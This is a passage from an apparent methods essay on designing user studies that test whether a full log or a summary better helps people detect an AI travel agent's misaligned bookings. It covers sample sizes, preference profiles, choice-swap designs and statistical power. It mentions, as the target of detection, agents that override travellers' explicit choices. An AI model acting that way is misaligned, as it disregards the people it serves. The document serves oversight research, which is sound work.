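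The eight-group comparison would need about 3,000 people, with 20 misaligned bookings each. The researcher also needs a good variety of bookings, because some are much easier to catch than others and a result based on a few may not apply to the rest. She could recruit even fewer people by having everyone use both tools, but Daniel might learn the profile from the summary and remember it when he switched to the log.

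### Cheaper designs

One compromise is to write several profiles and give each participant the one closest to her own wishes. She should find this easier than judging for a stranger. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared AI answers to programming requests from the point of view of invented users. They called the task "difficult" and "exhaustive", and some skimmed the longest answers. On requests tailored to these users, pairs of annotators agreed only 40% of the time, although there were few such requests, and their length and technical content may have contributed.

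Matching supports a claim about which tool works better for people who broadly share the wishes in a profile. It can't show how well someone follows instructions, because a participant who hates early flights could flag the 6:40 departure without having read the profile. It also leaves out people whose wishes resemble none of the profiles. The researcher has to decide in advance how participants should judge bookings where the profile still differs from their own taste.

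Participants could instead edit a draft profile until it describes them. This gives the researcher a written answer key that each participant has approved, so the researcher can make claims about violations of wishes that people have endorsed. But participants may leave a line in place because it sounds reasonable, and editing the profile makes them rehearse it just before the review.

Editing a profile might also change how closely people check the agent. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), whose subtitle is a warning that participation may drive overtrust, developed AI agents to represent participants' preferences about household energy. Participants received a copy of their agent's description and could ask for changes. The researcher planned to have each agent answer survey questions and compare its answers with the participant's own. A detection study could use the same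 check to test whether an edited profile predicts choices that its owner made separately. If helping to write a profile makes people trust the agent too much, the study would underestimate the hit rate for users who had no part in writing theirs, but its estimate would be realistic for a product that asks every user to edit a profile.

Researchers could also compare the tools without a profile by using a choice swap. They would let travellers choose a flight, secretly replace it, and show each traveller either the log or the summary at random. This design supports claims about which tool helps people notice that an agent has overridden an explicit choice, but not claims about decisions the traveller left to the agent.

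The researcher could also run a large study with assigned preferences, then a smaller one in which people judge by their own. She might test eight summaries in the first study and compare the best one with the log in the second. The first study supports claims about whether people can find the relevant information, and the second tests whether the summary's advantage holds when people use their own preferences.

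A small second study is a weak check, however. If the tools' true hit rates are 40% and 50%, and 100 people in each group judge one misaligned booking each, the researcher has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. The worse tool has about an 8% chance of scoring higher. The follow-up could reveal that an apparent 25-point advantage had become a large disadvantage, but not whether it had shrunk to 10 points.

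One study can also use both kinds of task. *The IIR evaluation model* (Borlund, 2003) proposes testing a search system by giving all participants the same invented scenarios, such as looking for information about the job market after graduating, and also having them search for something they really need. The shared scenarios make results comparable between people, and the real needs provide a baseline for judging whether the scenarios produce normal behaviour. Russell and Grimes recommend adding people's own tasks to assigned ones when the aim is to study how users behave.

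If the researcher rejects a tool using assigned preferences alone, neither arrangement can show whether it would have done better with genuine ones. This could happen to a full log whose extra details matter only to travellers with unwritten wishes. She should therefore include at least one tool of this kind in the follow-up, even if it did badly in the first study.
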